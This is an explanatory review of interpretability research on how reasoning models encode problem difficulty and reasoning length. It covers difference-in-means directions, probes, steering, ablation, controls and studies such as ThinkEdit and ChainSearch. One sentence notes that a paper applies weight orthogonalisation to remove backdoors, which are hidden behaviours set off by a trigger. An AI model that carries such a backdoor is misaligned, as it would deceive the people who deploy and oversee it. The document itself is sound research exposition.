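# Steering difficulty and thinking-effort directions in reasoning models

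## Reasoning length, problem difficulty and how activations are changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It usually writes more when a problem is harder. Before it starts writing, researchers can use its activations, the numbers it computes internally, to estimate the problem's difficulty and predict much of the length of its reasoning. To find out how these facts are connected, they change the activations, or the parts of the network that produce them, and measure how much the model then writes and how often it is right.

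### Reasoning models and the thinking block

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) turned such a model into a reasoning model with almost no instruction about how to reason. The company trained the first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever was rewarded. One part of the reward was for a correct final answer, and the other was for placing the reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags. Neither part depended on length, but the average response grew throughout training, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from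 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the growth came from a higher limit on response length, since responses became sharply longer when the company doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

The text between the two tags is the thinking block, and the closing tag is the end-of-thinking token. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the thinking block, so it excludes the final answer. The block ends when the model produces the end-of-thinking token, so anything that affects reasoning length must change either the text written before that token or the token's probability.

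DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* lists six of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on the open Qwen and Llama models. Most steering experiments use the versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose public weights let anyone inspect and alter the activations. QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 family, both from Alibaba, also appear repeatedly in these experiments. QwQ-32B is useful to compare with the 32-billion-parameter distilled model because the two share a parent model but differ in their reasoning training, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes.

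### Layers, heads and the residual stream

All these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At every token position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Its values at a given layer and position are the activations. In the standard account, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in full, each layer adds to the stream twice:

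new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. The stream is convenient to study because each component adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of those outputs. This is a slight simplification, since each layer also rescales its input, a step that interpretability work often leaves out of the equations.

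Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, takes a weighted mix of information from them and adds the result to the current position's stream. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, an experimenter can shrink, enlarge or delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer.

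### Finding a direction and using it

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property appears to vary. Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers, and suppose an experimenter recorded it at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. Two hard problems give (3, 2, 5) and (5, 0, 5), which average to (4, 1, 5). Two easy problems give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which average to (1, 1, 1). The difference in means is one average minus the other:

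r = (4, 1, 5) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 0, 4)

The vector r is a difficulty direction because it comes from the labels "hard" and "easy". Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

A linear probe uses the same data to fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to each problem's label, say 1 for hard and 0 for easy. Here the three numbers sum to 10 for each hard problem and to 3 for each easy one, so w = (1/7, 1/7, 1/7) and b = −3/7 fit all four problems exactly. For a new problem with activation (2, 3, 1), the probe returns 3/7, or about 0.43. The probe's direction, (1, 1, 1), has a cosine of 0.81 with r. The two differ because the probe gives weight to the second number, which has the same average in both groups but cancels the variation in the first number among the hard problems. Two teams with identical labels can therefore steer along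 different vectors if one uses r and the other uses a probe.

A probe with four free quantities can fit four problems without learning anything general, and real activations have thousands of numbers per problem. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on problems left out of the fitting. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer and at several closing tokens of the prompt, kept the one that did best on validation problems, and tested it once. Its predictions of how hard competition problems are for people had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true scores, where 1 would mean identical ordering. A comparison model that saw only which words each problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74, so a good part of the signal is available from the words alone.

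Even a very accurate probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. "Decodability is not causality", as Zhang and colleagues put it. Hence the interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs, and ablation subtracts whatever the stream contains along the direction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats the two side by side. In the notation used here:

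steering: h′ = h + λr

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

The number λ sets the strength of steering, and a negative λ pushes the other way. Applied to the toy model, the two operations give:

| | Original | Steering, λ = 0.5 | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard problem | (4, 1, 5) | (5.5, 1, 7) | (0.16, 1, −0.12) |
| Average easy problem | (1, 1, 1) | (2.5, 1, 3) | (0.16, 1, −0.12) |
| New problem | (2, 3, 1) | (3.5, 3, 3) | (0.8, 3, −0.6) |

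Steering shifts every activation vector by the same amount, so hard and easy problems stay as far apart as they were. Ablation makes the average activations for hard and easy problems identical. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction makes the model generate more tokens, while ablation tests whether reasoning length still rises with difficulty (the length–difficulty slope) once that direction no longer separates hard problems from easy ones. Both experiments need controls, such as a random vector of the same size, to provide much evidence about cause.

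Both operations leave the model's weights unchanged, and their effect ends when the experimenter stops intervening, whereas a weight edit lasts. One common edit, orthogonalisation, changes the matrix a component uses to write to the stream so that the component can no longer write along r̂. If a head would have added (2, 0, 1) to the toy stream, the edited head adds (0.8, 0, −0.6). Other components can still write along r̂, so editing a few heads is a narrower intervention than ablating the direction from the whole stream. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applies orthogonalisation to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

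### What "difficult" means

A difficulty direction is only as meaningful as the difficulty labels used to find it. Those labels come from several sources, and some are built into the test sets. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems. MATH contains competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5, and MATH500 (also written MATH-500) is a sample of 500 of them. AIME problems are harder still. Codeforces, a programming site, provides coding problems.

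Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a finer scale. It takes a table of who solved what and estimates a difficulty β for each question together with an ability θ for each solver. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A solver of ability 1 then has about a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The formula applies to both people and machines, so the phrase "IRT difficulty" is ambiguous. Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection that several probing studies use, includes scores of both kinds. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* that its scores for AMC problems (another American school competition) are based on students' results, while its scores for GSM8K are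 based on language models' results.

The third measure is the model's own failure rate: run the model several times on a question and count the wrong answers.

These measures agree less than one might expect. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models and compared it with human-centred measures. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with model-based difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of competition problems and difficulty estimated from 35 models. Human and model difficulty can differ because models can fail at things people find trivial, such as counting, and a trick that most students miss may be routine for a model that has seen it many times in training.

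Human difficulty also seems easier to decode from models' activations than the models' own difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell decoded student-based difficulty on AMC problems with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for model-based difficulty on GSM8K, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same AMC questions for both measures. They found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Noise probably explains part of the gap, since the team ran the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, only five times on each question, so its measured success rate could take only six values.

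The same team tested whether reasoning length follows how hard a problem is for students or how likely the model is to fail it. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, and this tendency was stronger at higher reasoning settings. The team concludes that length reflects difficulty for students, not for the model. However, the model also wrote more on problems it failed more often, so the data separate the two less clearly than this conclusion suggests.

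Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define a problem's difficulty as the shortest stretch of reasoning that suffices for a correct answer. They cut each chain of thought at its line breaks, forced the model to answer after every piece, and recorded the first point at which the answer was right. On benchmarks that combine images and text, many solved problems needed no written reasoning, but the models still wrote many lines. The extra text was sometimes just unnecessary, but in other cases the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised R1-VL's score on the MathVerse benchmark from 52.8% to 68.5%.

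Stopping a chain at its first correct answer requires the answer key. Testing a chain at dozens of points also gives it dozens of chances to hit the right answer by luck, which makes problems look easier than they are. Caldarella and colleagues found evidence against the luck explanation, since models abandoned correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

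### Does more reasoning help?

Across a set of problems, answers with longer reasoning tend to be less accurate. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell from the easiest puzzles to the hardest, from 83.8% to 5.7% for GPT-5, while the average output of the models tested rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and was 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% in the longest group, a few points below its peak. We can't conclude from these figures that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to both.

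Comparing attempts at the same problem removes that confusion. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this for people and models on visual puzzles. People took longer on their successful attempts than on their failed ones, while models produced longer chains of thought when they failed. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model results compare different models, and a model that fails often and writes at length could produce some of the pattern. Wang also points out that a system can distinguish harder problems from easier ones without having a sensible rule for how much more work to spend on them, which is directly relevant to steering.

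Reasoning length affects accuracy mostly on questions of intermediate difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled many answers per question from three Qwen3 models and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. On questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about as long as in the average correct answer, or slightly shorter, and fell off on both sides. Accuracy barely changed with length on easier and harder questions, partly because it has little room to vary when a model nearly always or nearly never solves a question. The paper's training experiment is better evidence. Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for short answers shortened its reasoning on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy hardly moved on the easiest and hardest questions, but it rose on many of the partly solved ones.

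Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled reasoning length directly. They appended the word "Wait" if the model began to stop before reaching its token budget, and forced the end-of-thinking token when it reached the budget. On MATH-500, the best budget for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model rose from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems (Level 1) to 7,500 for the hardest (Level 5). On 60 AIME problems, each additional 500 tokens initially raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The gain fell to 0.1 points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, and beyond that each additional 500 tokens lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

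The diminishing returns are clear, but the decline is less clear. Accuracy fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a longer budget turned right answers wrong (losses) or wrong answers right (gains), and they found that losses overtake gains at about 7,000 tokens. Those counts conflict with their accuracy figures, which rise by 1.1 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens even though the counts show 18 more losses than gains over that range.

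Accuracy is a poor guide to what a steering intervention did. On a test set of mostly easy problems, a model's reasoning can become thousands of tokens shorter without lowering its score, whatever the steering vector represents. Reasoning length, and how steeply it rises with problem difficulty, is more informative.

Does a model's internal estimate of a problem's difficulty control how long the model reasons, or does the estimate only correlate with a separate mechanism that controls length?

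## What a steering experiment can show about cause

That question leaves out a third possibility, that nothing sets the length in advance. All three possibilities fit the observations so far. Telling them apart requires changing the activations, and even then a positive result is easy to misread.

### Three accounts of reasoning length

On the difficulty-sets-length account, the model estimates how hard the problem is, and later computation turns that estimate into an amount of reasoning:

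prompt → difficulty estimate → reasoning length

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a direction from difficulty labels and found that reasoning got longer when they added it and shorter when they subtracted it. They concluded that models plan how much to reason before they begin.

On the shared-causes account, the prompt gives rise to a difficulty estimate and, separately, to a length signal. A problem with many conditions might raise both, for instance, but only the length signal affects how much the model writes:

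prompt → difficulty estimate

prompt → length signal → reasoning length

*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* reports a deliberation direction that changes reasoning length and shows no sign of overlap with the encoding of task complexity.

On the stop-or-continue account, the model does not plan how long to think. At each point, the end-of-thinking token has some probability that depends on the text so far. Hard problems take longer because the model needs more text to reach something that looks like a finished answer. If a model has a 5% chance of stopping at the end of each paragraph, it will write 1/0.05 = 20 paragraphs on average. A steering vector that lowers the chance to 4% raises the average to 25, even though the model had no planned length to change.

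A probe's ability to predict reasoning length from the prompt doesn't rule this account out, because the length can be predictable even if the model never plans beyond its next step.

Some behavioural evidence favours it. If the prompt alone fixed the length, successful and failed attempts at the same problem should be about equally long. On visual puzzles, Wang found longer chains of thought in models' failed attempts. At comparable lengths, the failed attempts also contained 0.43 more hedging markers, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. The length results were mixed on a relational-reasoning task called Cortes. Successful attempts were longer when Wang analysed the models alone, but failed ones were longer when people and models shared one estimate of each item's difficulty. Both results are uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors on that task.

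The answer may also differ between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* compared correct attempts at the same problem and found that redundancy in the reasoning varied more between attempts for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version than for QwQ and Qwen3. The paper infers that the R1 models write more when an attempt runs into difficulty, while QwQ and Qwen3 write at a habitual length. This is weak evidence, because the paper had at most three attempts per problem and measured the spread in redundancy, not in length.

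The accounts make different predictions about three interventions:

| Intervention | Difficulty sets length | Shared causes | Stop or continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add difficulty | Reasoning gets longer | No change | No change, unless the direction also alters the probability of stopping |
| Remove difficulty | Hard problems no longer get more reasoning than easy ones | Hard problems still get more | Hard problems still get more |
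| Vary difficulty while holding the length signal fixed | Length changes, if the intervention comes before the model has computed a length | No change | No change |

A real model could combine them, for example by starting from a rough plan and departing from it when an attempt goes badly. What an experiment can show also depends on where it steers. Many experiments steer at every token of the reasoning, which can shift the probability of stopping under any of the accounts. Steering only at the end of the prompt is a better test of planning, but an imperfect one, because attention heads at later positions can still read from the altered position.

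### How a difficulty direction can change length by accident

The table assumes that the experimenter has a pure difficulty direction. In practice, hard problems differ from easy ones in many ways, such as getting longer reasoning, and a difference in means picks up all of these differences.

Suppose two numbers describe the relevant part of the activations. The first is the difficulty estimate, which has no effect on length. The second is the length signal, and each unit of it adds 1,000 tokens. The shared-causes account is therefore true by construction. If hard problems exceed easy ones by 4 units of difficulty and 3 units of length signal, the difference in means is (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). Steering one unit along it adds

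0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 tokens

The experimenter derived the direction using only difficulty labels, and it has a cosine of 0.8 with the true difficulty axis. Adding it lengthens the reasoning, but the whole effect comes from its component along the length axis, and difficulty has no effect here.

The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. Steering by two units adds 1,200 tokens and steering by minus one unit removes 600, so the effect is proportional to the steering strength. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no component along the length axis, so it would have almost no effect, and the comparison would make the effect look specific to the difficulty direction.

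What does reveal it is subtracting the length component before steering:

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

Steering along the remainder adds no tokens. It requires a good estimate of the length axis, so an experimenter needs to find problems that are equally hard but produce reasoning of different lengths. Repeated attempts at one problem can't provide this estimate, because the activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time.

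*DyCon* (2026) deliberately uses the number of remaining tokens as a proxy for difficulty, after finding that hidden states from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 fall into similar regions whether they are grouped by difficulty level or by remaining length. That may be sensible for a method that aims to control reasoning, but a direction built from such labels cannot separate difficulty from remaining length.

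Steering vectors for other properties have the same problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector that reliably changes behaviour gives the experimenter a "control handle", but that further evidence is needed to show that the model itself uses it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that geometrically different vectors, including ones altered by perpendicular perturbations, produced equivalent behaviour, so successful steering could not show which vector, if any, represented the trait.

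### Testing the slope

A more decisive experiment removes the difficulty information and asks whether the length–difficulty slope flattens. Take a model that writes 2,000 tokens on Level 1 problems, 5,000 on Level 3 and 8,000 on Level 5, and consider two possible results of an intervention:

| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Average | Slope per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
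| Everything longer | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Slope gone | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the model's estimate of difficulty determines how much it writes, then a model that can't tell hard problems from easy ones should write about the same amount on both. A study that reports only average length would count longer responses on all problems as an effect, but would count the flat slope of length against difficulty as a failure, even though this account predicts it.

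The slope in tokens can change even when the relative effect of difficulty doesn't. An intervention that halves every chain of thought also halves the slope, to 750 tokens per level, but Level 5 problems still get four times as much reasoning as Level 1 problems. Using ratios or the logarithm of length avoids this error. The relationship between difficulty and length also isn't always linear. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini (2025) used more thinking tokens as puzzles grew more complex, up to a threshold that differed by model, and then used fewer, while still well below their token limits. A single line fitted to that whole range could be nearly flat even without an intervention. Making a very hard problem "look harder" might also shorten the reasoning, even if difficulty does set length.

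Researchers have drawn the same distinction using ordinary effort settings instead of steering. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and concluded that a larger budget did not change how closely their token counts followed how much work the same problems take people. The amount a model writes can therefore be separate from how it spreads that amount over problems.

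Ablating a mixed direction can flatten the slope even when difficulty has no effect on token count. In the two-number example, a hard problem sits at (4, 3) relative to an easy one at (0, 0) and gets 3,000 more tokens, none of them because of difficulty. Ablating the mixed direction (0.8, 0.6) moves the hard problem to (0, 0) and removes the slope. Ablating the pure difficulty axis would leave the hard problem at (0, 3), where it would still get 3,000 more tokens than the easy one.

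Erasing every direction that predicts difficulty doesn't solve this, because a length signal that is larger for hard problems also predicts difficulty and is erased too. If the slope survives a thorough erasure throughout the network, no linearly readable difficulty estimate was producing it. If the slope flattens, losing either signal could explain it, so the experimenter has to repeat the ablation while protecting the length signal. The repeat also has to act at a layer before the model converts its difficulty estimate into a length signal. After that point, deleting the estimate has no effect, even if the estimate was the original cause.

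No published study seems to have run this test on a reasoning model. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* comes closest. It erased linearly readable information about difficulty from recorded activations, then re-examined the shape of the path they trace. The model had already written its text by then, so the erasure could not affect reasoning length.

### Adding a direction and removing it

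Steering and ablation test different claims, as the previous section explained, and an experiment can clearly support one and refute the other.

A large artificial push along a direction might change reasoning length even if that direction barely varies between real problems. Removing the direction would then leave the slope unchanged. This pattern can also appear when the network stores the same information in two places. Removing one copy has no effect because the network can still use the other, but a push on either copy changes reasoning length. Ablating one copy would then fail to show that the model uses the information.

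The standard ablation formula sets the component along the direction to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If real problems range from 5 to 9 along a difficulty direction, a value of 0 corresponds to a problem easier than any the model has seen, so average length may drop. Setting every problem's value to the average, 7, removes the differences between problems while leaving a typical problem unchanged.

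### Controls

The most common control direction is a random vector with the same norm, or size, as the direction under test. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. There are also tougher controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-in-means steering at 109 settings with vectors of equal norm, vectors made by the same procedure from shuffled labels, and vectors chosen to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three kinds of control stayed near zero.

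Random control vectors can also change a model's behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models between Chinese and English and found that random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. A steering effect should therefore be compared with the effect of random vectors on the same model, not with zero. A control made from the same data as the steering vector can also retain part of the real direction by chance. *SteerCheck* (2026) sets out to measure this for vectors built with randomly flipped signs.

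The most useful control for the mixed-direction problem is a vector for a rival concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests whether vectors for two opposed ethical frameworks each raise their own framework's score more than the other vector does. Comparison with a random vector is a much weaker test, because a random vector has no content. For a difficulty direction, the obvious rivals are a length direction and a direction for some surface feature, such as the number of words in the problem. If the length direction does everything the difficulty direction does, and does it more strongly per unit, the simplest explanation is that the difficulty direction's effects come from the length component mixed into it.

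Dose-response is another check. Larger values of λ should have larger effects, and a negative λ should reverse them, at least over a moderate range. If both +λ and −λ lengthen the reasoning, the intervention is probably damaging the model. A response that follows the expected pattern makes damage less likely, but as the 600-token example showed, it doesn't show which part of a vector is responsible.

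Length measurements can also be distorted because experimenters stop generation at a maximum number of tokens, which affects hard problems most. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, reran AIME 2025 problems on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and found that 56.7% of its chains of thought exceeded a 10,000-token limit from an earlier study. A cap can produce a false result on the slope test. Suppose steering adds 2,000 tokens to every problem in the table above and the cap is 8,000. The three levels then measure 4,000, 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the slope drops from 1,500 to 1,000 without any change in how the model handles difficulty. Studies should at least report how many attempts reached the cap at each level.

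Long output may not be reasoning. A model pushed too far from its normal activations can repeat a phrase until it hits the cap, and a token count alone can't distinguish this from long reasoning. Counting repeated word sequences can help detect it. The count should be compared with that of the same model unsteered, because repetition also occurs without any intervention. On Cortes, Wang found that the rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, after adjusting for length.

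### A perfect probe with nothing behind it

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a direction's label can be badly misleading. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from LogiQA 2.0 as examples of deduction, 250 from ARC-Challenge as examples of induction, and 250 from αNLI as examples of abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the "reasoning mode" with 100% accuracy.

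But each mode came from a single dataset, so a probe that detected only the dataset would score just as well. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to subtract the part of the activations predictable from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

The paper's conclusion that the probe had been detecting format is slightly too strong. The dataset labels and mode labels are identical in this design, so subtracting everything the dataset predicts also subtracts everything the mode predicts, and accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance. The paper acknowledges that this step may have removed real signal. The result does show that the probe's 100% accuracy was not evidence for separate reasoning modes.

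The steering experiment bears more directly on cause. The team took up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong and steered it from one mode towards another. Steering recovered the right answer in 40.0% of cases, but 20 random directions of equal size recovered 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the real direction, giving a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. On a multiple-choice question, any disturbance that makes the model pick again will sometimes make it pick correctly. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest real effect. It also ran with thinking switched off, so it is relevant to reasoning length only as a lesson in method.

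A difficulty direction found by contrasting GSM8K and AIME problems has the same weakness, because the two sets also differ in vocabulary, topic and layout. Contrasting the five difficulty levels within MATH is safer, though the mix of topics could still change from level to level.

### ChainSearch: length can change for no clear reason

Nwadike and colleagues avoided the dataset problem by building their own task, ChainSearch. The model gets six numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target between 100 and 999. It writes out each step, and when it abandons an approach, it writes BACK and returns to an earlier state. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on this task, and it solved 71% of the test problems. Because the puzzle is exact, they could check at every step whether the target could still be reached.

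Linear probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct, and their predictions improved as the solution went on. By the end, a probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 94% of the time. But steering towards "correct" did not help, so decodable information does not always give a usable steering direction.

Steering did not reliably improve the model's accuracy. The team tried directions from probes, from differences in means and from direct optimisation, in which they froze the model and adjusted a vector until it made a right answer as likely as possible. They varied the layer, the component, the position and the strength. In tests on 256 problems where they steered attention heads, the two best settings each corrected five wrong answers, but the one using a difference in means also made four right answers wrong, and the one using an optimised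 vector made three wrong. A probe direction applied to all 22 available heads corrected three answers and made seven wrong. Reversing the sign made no consistent difference, and heads chosen for how well they separated right from wrong did no better than heads chosen at random.

The most surprising result is that the optimised vectors failed. This may be because the training kept the model's earlier text fixed, so a vector could make the right final expression more likely after a given search without making the model search better.

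The interventions did, however, change how long the solutions were, how often the model went BACK and whether its final expression was readable. These changes differed by method, component and position, with no common pattern. A 3-million-parameter model that plays one number game is very different from QwQ-32B, and the directions represented correctness, not difficulty. Even so, the experiment is a useful baseline for claims about length, because steering along a direction with no evident role in setting length still changed the length. A shift in token count therefore needs a consistent sign, a sensible dose-response and a comparison with a rival direction before it counts as evidence that the model used the steered direction to control how long it thinks.

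## Steering along the difference between long and short reasoning

The ChainSearch directions did not consistently change length, but none of them came from comparing long solutions with short ones. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) built a direction from that comparison, without difficulty labels. Adding it made three distilled R1 models reason for longer, and subtracting it shortened their reasoning.

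### How ThinkEdit builds its length direction

Sun and colleagues collected a model's responses to 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and counted the tokens in each thinking block. Chains of more than 1,000 tokens formed the long group and chains of fewer than 100 formed the short group. They left the rest out when computing the direction. They then reran the model on each problem with its finished chain and recorded the residual stream at every token of the chain. They recorded it twice in each layer, just after the attention output is added and just after the feed-forward output is added.

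For either reading, let h(i, t) be the activation at layer ℓ for token t of chain i, and let T(i) be the number of tokens in that chain. The average for the long group is

m_long = mean over long chains i of [ (1/T(i)) × Σ h(i, t) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the chain. The short group has a matching average, m_short, and the length direction at that layer is

v = m_long − m_short

This is a difference in means, but the team averaged within each chain before averaging across chains, so a chain of 5,000 tokens has the same weight as one of 1,001. Each layer has two vectors, one for attention and one for feed-forward.

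To steer, the team applied h ← h + αv at every layer, using that layer's own vector v and an α between −0.08 and +0.08. A positive α pushes towards longer reasoning. Each addition is at most 8% of the gap between the two groups, but the residual stream carries it forward to later layers, so the additions accumulate. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers. If the vector were the same in every layer, an α of 0.08 would shift the stream by 32 × 0.08 = 2.56 times the gap, not counting how the layers respond to the additions. The vectors differ between layers, so this is only a rough estimate of the total shift.

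### What happened to length and accuracy

The team tested distilled R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the first 200 problems of the GSM8K test set and on 140 Level 5 problems from MATH, 20 from each of its seven categories. The thinking block was limited to 8,192 tokens on GSM8K and 16,384 on MATH. When a model reached the limit, the team prompted it to answer immediately.

Reasoning length rose with α in all three models and on both test sets, with either the attention or the feed-forward vectors. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every case. Steering towards longer reasoning raised the 8B model's GSM8K accuracy by about 10 percentage points and also improved the 14B model's, but it lowered the 1.5B model's by about 10 points. On the hard MATH problems there was no clear trend, though moderate steering sometimes raised accuracy slightly and strong steering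 often lowered it.

The 10-point changes are probably real, because the standard error is about 2.8 points with 200 problems and an accuracy near 80%. With 140 problems it is about 3 points, so a gain of a few points on hard MATH could easily have gone unnoticed.

The small model's decline is harder to explain. Longer chains give a model more chances to abandon a correct answer, as Caldarella and colleagues observed, but a steered model can also start repeating itself. Sun and colleagues don't report how many steered chains repeated themselves or reached the limit.

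They expected short reasoning to do harm because they had noticed that the distilled models' accuracy dropped by about 20 points on Level 5 MATH problems when the models reasoned very briefly. Their figures for the unmodified models suggest that this pattern is rather narrow. On Level 5 problems, the 8B model got 78.6% right among the shortest 5% of its responses, against 85.5% overall, but it got 93.4% right among the shortest 20%. On GSM8K, the shortest fifth of its responses was more accurate than its average, at 85.8% against 82.3%. The steering experiment is better evidence because it compares the same problems with and without steering. It shows that shortening reasoning along this direction lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show whether other ways of shortening would.

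### The middle layers

Sun and colleagues also steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, using the feed-forward vectors with α = ±1 so that a single layer received the full difference between the groups. Steering the middle layers changed both length and accuracy the most, so they looked there for attention heads that contribute to short reasoning.

However, the same α doesn't produce an equally large change at every layer. The residual stream usually grows as it passes through a network, so the vector may be much smaller at an early layer than at a late one, and steering an early layer might have little effect only for that reason. Steering a late layer has a different disadvantage, because few layers remain to respond to the change. The experiment therefore shows where adding this vector works best, which may not be where the model determines how long to reason. Scaling the vectors to the same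 fraction of the stream's size at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

By contrast, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, found that a small set of activations in the last few layers strongly affects output length and self-reflection. They amplified those activations and inserted "wait" tokens to get language models to reason at length without the usual expensive training. Their intervention and aim differ from those of the previous study, so both findings can be correct, but together they give little support to the idea that one part of the network controls length.

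### What the length direction encodes

*ThinkEdit* describes reasoning length as "governed by a linear direction". Experimenters can clearly control length by steering along this direction, but it is much less certain what the direction represents inside the model, because long and short chains of reasoning differ in more than length.

In one of the paper's examples, a dance class has 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and the remainder take hip-hop. The model has to find the percentage who take hip-hop. The unsteered 8B model worked through the numbers in a chatty first person, checked them and tried a second method. With α = +0.04, it also tried fractions, got 55%, noticed the conflict with its earlier result, found the mistake and then redid the problem with variables. With α = −0.04, the thinking block contained only a plan, written as impersonal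 instructions, which listed the quantities to calculate without calculating them. The model did the arithmetic in its final answer, after the end-of-thinking token. It reached the correct answer of 60% in all three cases.

Part of the reduction in the short version therefore came from moving work out of the thinking block and into text that reasoning length doesn't count. The style changed too. A chain of under 100 tokens has little room for a worked solution with checks, and Sun and colleagues describe overly short reasoning as abstract or high-level. Their direction may largely separate conversational working-out from terse planning. A model that writes conversationally will produce more tokens even if it has no internal quantity for length. To test this, one could build a direction from conversational and impersonal texts of equal length and see whether it changes reasoning length just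 as much.

The difference in means may also partly reflect position in the text. The average token is about 500 tokens into a 1,000-token chain but at most about 50 tokens into a short one, so the difference will include anything in the activations that tracks progress. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, describes separate work that controls length with a vector for this kind of progress. Progress probably isn't the main component here, because steering towards later positions should make a model finish sooner, but Sun and colleagues found that steering towards long chains made it finish later.

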